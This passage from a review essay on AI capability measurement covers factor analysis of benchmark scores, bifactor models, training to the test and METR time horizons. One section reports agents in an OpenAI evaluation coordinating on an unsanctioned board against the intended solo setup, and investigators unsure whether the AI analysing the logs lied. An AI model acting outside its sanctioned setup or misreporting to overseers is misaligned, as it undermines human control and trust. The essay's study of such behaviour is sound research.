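Even on completed tasks, the measure doesn't isolate collaboration. If the baker had harvested, ground, collected firewood and baked while the miller did nothing useful, four of the eight actions would have contributed, giving an effectiveness of 0.5. That is not far below the 0.625 for real teamwork. Counting the graph's arrows from one agent's action to another's would measure collaboration more directly, because only those arrows show that the agents depended on each other. The effectiveness ratio also penalises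 sensible precautions, such as guarding a partner against a monster that never comes.

The judge's decisions seem fairly sound. A person independently labelled 84 actions and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of them. The four models also ranked in the same order when two other language models judged the actions. Shu and colleagues told the judge to include anything even somewhat helpful, so they regard the figures as upper limits on the share of useful actions.

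### A large team nobody planned

All these teams worked together because a prompt told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during an evaluation. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to one another and that some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group.

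This is hard to reconcile with models that score 6% in a survival game or lose track of a maze when they have to share the map. One explanation is that these agents were more capable, since they included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the ALEM or AgentWorld results. The tasks also required a different kind of coordination. An agent can read a message board at any time and use whatever it finds there, while ALEM's strictest tasks require agents to stand around the same target and act in the same step. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro earned only 18% of the available reward on those tasks.

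A group can also look well coordinated just because it is large. If 1,200 agents worked independently and each had a 0.5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would solve it would be 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The volume of messages, about 58 per agent, is not a sign of good coordination either, as GPT-5 Mini's results in AgentWorld suggest.

The records are difficult to interpret. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them because there was not enough time to read everything by hand. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. The account of agents sacrificing themselves also rests partly on the agents' written explanations of their reasons, which can be unreliable. Selection is also a problem, since a group of agents that ignored the board or argued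 on it to no effect would probably not have attracted an outside investigation.

The case is still informative about agents' propensity to collaborate, because its agents sought each other out without being asked. ALEM and AgentWorld cannot show whether agents would do this, because their prompts name the teammates and set a common goal. It is unknown whether coordinating helped the agents, because there was no comparison group and nobody measured what it added. To find out, a tester could give two equally large groups of agents the same harmless task and computing budget in a secure environment, and let only one group use a message board.

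## Statistical studies of whether the scores track general capability

Testing a few models can show whether they have an ability, but researchers need scores from many models on many tests to learn whether that ability rises with general capability. They usually use factor analysis to summarise how the scores vary together.

### Factor analysis from a small table

Suppose five models take three tests:

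| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 13 | 23 |
| B | 29 | 49 | 23 |
| C | 38 | 50 | 68 |
| D | 59 | 51 | 53 |
| E | 92 | 87 | 83 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation between maths and coding is 0.82, and knowledge correlates at 0.80 with each of them. In factor analysis, a researcher checks whether a single unobserved quantity, the factor, could account for these correlations. Each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is enough, the correlation between any two tests j and k is

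r = λⱼ × λₖ.

Loadings of 0.90 for maths, 0.91 for coding and 0.88 for knowledge fit the table closely. For example, the predicted correlation between maths and coding is 0.90 × 0.91, or about 0.82. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which averages about 80% across the three tests.

Some researchers use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. It also counts some variation specific to one test, so its percentages are higher. For these five models, it gives 87%.

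Finding a general factor does not show how capable the models are. If every model lost ten points on every test, the correlations and loadings would stay the same, so a group of weak models can have as strong a general factor as a group of strong ones.

A general factor can also arise without a single general ability inside each model. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. One alternative he cites is the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's theory that each test draws on many small skills, some of which it shares with other tests. If two tests each depend on 100 equally important, unrelated skills and share 80 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.80 without any general ability.

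### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation overall and at least 58% in each benchmark (every loading was above 0.76). A comparison with random data gave no reason to add a second factor.

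Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. They built a benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model must work out a grid's pattern to complete it. In a test of spatial working memory, it must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it must work out an unstated rule from feedback and detect when the rule changes. None of these directly tests metacognition, curiosity or collaboration, though card sorting requires some exploration.

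The NeuroCognition results cover ten models. The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (the original ten plus one that uses images). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. If the true correlation is close to 0.86, the standard benchmark average accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the average NeuroCognition score.

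Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average score on standard benchmarks. They had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, but only six models had taken both tests. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the two tests measure abstract visual reasoning that standard benchmarks often miss.

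Difficulty reading images could also explain the result, because a model that misreads a picture may fail a test of reasoning. Models generally did better on text versions of the tests than on image versions. By contrast, people scored about 81% on the image version of Raven's matrices in earlier research, while a separate group of nine people averaged 43% to 44% on the text versions. In the spatial memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no new information about the boxes.

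### Correlations created by time

Later models score higher on almost everything, which can create a correlation between two tests that measure no common ability. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age.

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 across models, and their correlations with release date are 0.90 and 0.85. The correlation that remains with date held fixed is

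(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.230,

or about 0.15. Among models released at the same time, a high score on one test would be little reason to expect a high score on the other.

Controlling for release date can remove some of the variation due to general ability. If models improved over time because their general ability grew, release date is partly a measure of that ability. A partial correlation of 0.15 could then mean that general ability is real but differs little between models of the same age.

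Small studies of the three abilities have the same problem. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, newer and more capable models tended to make better decisions about which questions to delegate. That trend alone can't show whether general capability improved their self-knowledge or both improved over the same period.

Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor comes from models improving over time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in the raw scores and 77% after he removed the time trend. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71. Shared improvement over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

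The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising in different methods, but each percentage comes from only seven models. The underlying correlations average about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.46 to 0.99, which includes 0.71.

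Saturation may also have weakened the correlations, and Krakauer doesn't correct for it when comparing the two periods. His figure of 64% for later models is based on only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in any period.

His argument that abilities trade off against one another has a further weakness. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that improvement in one ability comes at the expense of another. However, the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on others. With K tests whose remaining scores vary equally, this forces the average correlation to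 be

−1 / (K − 1),

which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's result is almost exactly what the subtraction would produce without any trade-off.

Scores on competition mathematics and advanced science questions still correlated at 0.59, and scores on grade-school word problems and short programming tasks at 0.53. These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities, difficult reasoning and carrying out routine steps, though the evidence comes from the same 19 models.

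### Separating general ability from benchmark skill

A larger study allows for both kinds of ability from the start. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In their preferred model, called a bifactor model, the chance of answering a question correctly is

P = σ(a·g + c·s − b).

Here g is the AI system's general ability, s is its ability specific to that benchmark, and b sets the question's difficulty. The weights a and c set how much each ability matters, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in the formula for capability. If a, b and c are all 1, a system with g = 2 and s = 0 has a 73% chance of answering the question correctly, and so does a system with g = 1 and s = 1. Scores on other benchmarks can distinguish the two systems, but a score on this one can't.

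Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor whichever questions they sampled. It also rose with model size. To judge how consistent the relationship was, they used

reliability = β² / (β² + τ²),

where β is the average effect of size and τ is the spread of that effect across contexts. The general factor's reliability of 0.97 implies a spread about 18% as large as the average effect. For raw benchmark scores, a similar index was 0.53, which implies a spread of 94%. The researchers warn that the two indices aren't directly interchangeable, but the difference suggests that general ability follows size much more predictably than individual benchmark scores do.

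When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by their general factor instead of their published average, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of the original top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The order at the very top was therefore much less stable than the general order, which matters for anyone using a leaderboard to identify the most capable systems.

The sample is less informative than 4,000 independent models would be because many entries are modified or merged versions of the same few originals. The analysis only partly corrects for this by allowing for differences between contributors. The benchmark-specific factors are also uncertain because flexible statistical models could fit the data well even after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. This suggests that benchmark names are an incomplete guide to which questions belong together.

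### Whether abilities group in models as they do in people

If metacognition is a distinct ability, tests of it should correlate more closely with one another than with tests of memory or social reasoning. Hou and colleagues looked for such groupings in CogBattery, using 54 open models and 13 tasks. They divided the tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition, following the human research the tasks came from.

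The largest shared dimension accounted for 39% of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The researchers left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other 12. Adding the family's scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and the interval around that estimate included zero. About 15% of the 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well as the psychological groups.

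The method could have detected groupings as strong as those in people. When Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groupings that strong, the correct groups ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 simulations. In data from 345 people on five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.16 higher within groups than between them, while in models it was 0.02 lower. But the interval for the difference between people and models included zero, so the comparison doesn't establish that models lack the human structure.

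Evidence about metacognition is especially limited because only two tasks measure it. In one, models rate their confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions. The other is the grammar task, in which they place low or high bets. Always betting high can be sensible, but 29 of the 37 models that never changed their bet always bet low, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 86.7% of the strings correctly.

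The labels for the bets explain much of the weak relationship between betting and stated confidence. Hou and colleagues repeated the task with 51 models, calling the bets A and B and then swapping what the letters meant. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time across both versions. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for a letter, so the weak relationship can't show that metacognition consists of separate abilities.

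Hou and colleagues had no human group they could use to compare groupings that had taken both metacognition tasks. Their reference data for the confidence task came from 181 people in a 2020 study by Mazancieux and colleagues, *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* Human research only partially supports a general factor for metacognition. People who are confident on one task tend to be confident on others, but their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones carries over less consistently. The first pattern could come from a general habit of confidence, so only the second bears on whether one score can represent a person's metacognition.

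### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Another limitation of factor analysis is that its results can change when researchers add new models or benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining the abilities in advance. The same team's *ADELE technical blog* justifies the approach by arguing that all cognitive tasks may draw on a moderate number of common abilities.

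Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each one. A rating of 0 means the question makes no demand on the ability that the scale covers, and 5 or more means a very high demand. Three scales concern metacognition: identifying relevant information, monitoring one's thinking and recognising what one does and doesn't know. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions.

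For each ability, the researchers then plot a model's success against the level of demand, using only questions that don't demand a higher level of any other ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester included each of the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

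The researchers also used a question's demands and past results to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predictors separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

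| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based predictor still reached 0.75, and Zhou and colleagues report that the other two fell much more sharply. The ratings therefore contain information that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, although the advantage over a fine-tuned model on new tasks is small.

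Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary published after the study appeared in *Nature*, describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's area under the curve for familiar tasks, which was 0.88 in the earlier version of the paper, rather than the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an area under the curve of only 0.5.

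The results are only indirect evidence about metacognition. The researchers scored whether the models' answers were correct, not whether the models knew which ones were. A model could score highly for recognising what it does and doesn't know by correctly answering questions that seemed to require this ability, even if it was equally confident in all its answers. The metacognition ratings also correlated closely with ratings for learning and abstraction. A predictor using just six of the measures did about as well as the full version, so the method's success doesn't show that the metacognition scales were needed.

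### Which abilities have large-sample evidence

Metacognition is the only one of the three abilities that has been compared directly with a measure related to general capability across more than 50 models. In CogBattery, the area under the curve for stated confidence rose by 0.123 (interval 0.060 to 0.187) with each tenfold increase in model size. This strengthens earlier evidence that larger models often assess themselves better. But size is only a rough measure of general capability, and the area under the curve also depends on skill at the task.

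Stated confidence may also understate how much information the models have about whether their answers are correct. For 41 models with suitable data, token probabilities gave an average area of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions. If larger models are mainly better at expressing this information, stated confidence could improve with size even when the information itself doesn't.

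Studies of collaboration have used fewer models and have not compared their scores with a general factor drawn from other benchmarks. The maze study by Davidson and colleagues covered 32 models, and ALEM covered 13. ALEM's base and coordination scores mostly rose together, but both came from the same game. These studies therefore do not test whether collaboration rises with general capability across a large sample.

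Evidence for curiosity is weaker still. Engländer and colleagues' main comparison covered three models, and the link they reported between curiosity prompts and better results came from only one of them. ARC-AGI-3 covers more systems but doesn't test unprompted exploration, so a correlation between its scores and other benchmarks would not show whether curiosity tracks general capability.

### Training to the test

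Even a proxy that tracks general capability today may stop doing so once developers train on it. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.9 on a general factor g. With all quantities measured in standard deviations, a model's score is

score = 0.9g + 0.44s,

where s is everything specific to the test. If training raises s by 1 and leaves g unchanged, the score rises by 0.44. Anyone relying on the old relationship would expect g to have risen by about 0.9 × 0.44, or 0.40. The inferred improvement in general ability would be entirely false.

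Hardy and colleagues found a pattern like this for IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions a program can check, such as using a particular format. Models listed as having a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 higher on the ability specific to IFEval but 0.22 lower on the general factor. For comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05. The study didn't assign models to different kinds of training, so other differences between them may have contributed. The result also doesn't show cheating, since following instructions is a useful skill and the training may have improved it without improving much else.

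Training experiments give more direct evidence that a proxy can fail. In Cacioli's experiment, science training made a model more confident in its right answers, but its confidence became no better at distinguishing them from wrong answers. Hanabi agents that do well with copies of themselves can fail with unfamiliar partners. A curiosity test could fail in the same way if developers trained agents to open every unexplained file, useful or not.

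There is also evidence that some improvements on known tests reflect real ability. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen than on those it had seen. In Engländer and colleagues' experiments, copies of a model that were trained on varied terminal tasks found more solutions over ten attempts in AppWorld than copies trained on AppWorld alone. Training can build an ability that carries over to other tasks if the training tasks are varied enough.

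The strong general factor that remained in Krakauer's analysis counts against an extreme version of the worry that developers train for the benchmarks, because scores would stop varying together if developers trained separately for individual benchmarks. But a developer that trained hard for all the popular benchmarks would raise all its scores at once, so differences in how much effort developers put into benchmarks could look like differences in general ability.

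To tell whether a model has really improved or was only trained to the test, a researcher has to measure the ability in a form that the training didn't cover. For metacognition, this could mean training a model on confidence ratings and then scoring its decisions to delegate. For collaboration, it could mean testing the model with new partners, and for exploration, in environments with different rules. These checks need regular replacement because developers can eventually train on the new forms too.

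### Measuring completed work

Critics of proxies can argue that researchers should skip abilities and measure what people want from an AI system, which is completed work. METR does this with time horizons. It records how long tasks take skilled people, has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simplified version is

P = σ(k · log₂(h/t)),

where t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The slope k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on about 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success is only about one and a half hours.

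The unit is easier to interpret than a score for metacognition, and it doesn't depend on a theory of which abilities make up intelligence. An agent also benefits from recognising its mistakes or looking for missing information when this helps it finish the work. An agent that completes the work gets full credit even if it doesn't resemble a person.

The strongest systems have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. A correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

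Longer tasks would extend the range, but they take people days or weeks, so each human measurement is expensive. Tasks that a program can check are easier to use, but they leave out much of the work people do. A long horizon on software tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a system would negotiate a contract or manage a clinic.

Time horizons also don't replace tests of the three abilities, which could help explain why an agent failed a long task. Because the tester chooses the goal, a time horizon gives little information about what the agent would investigate on its own. An agent can also reach a long time horizon without ever coordinating with a partner.
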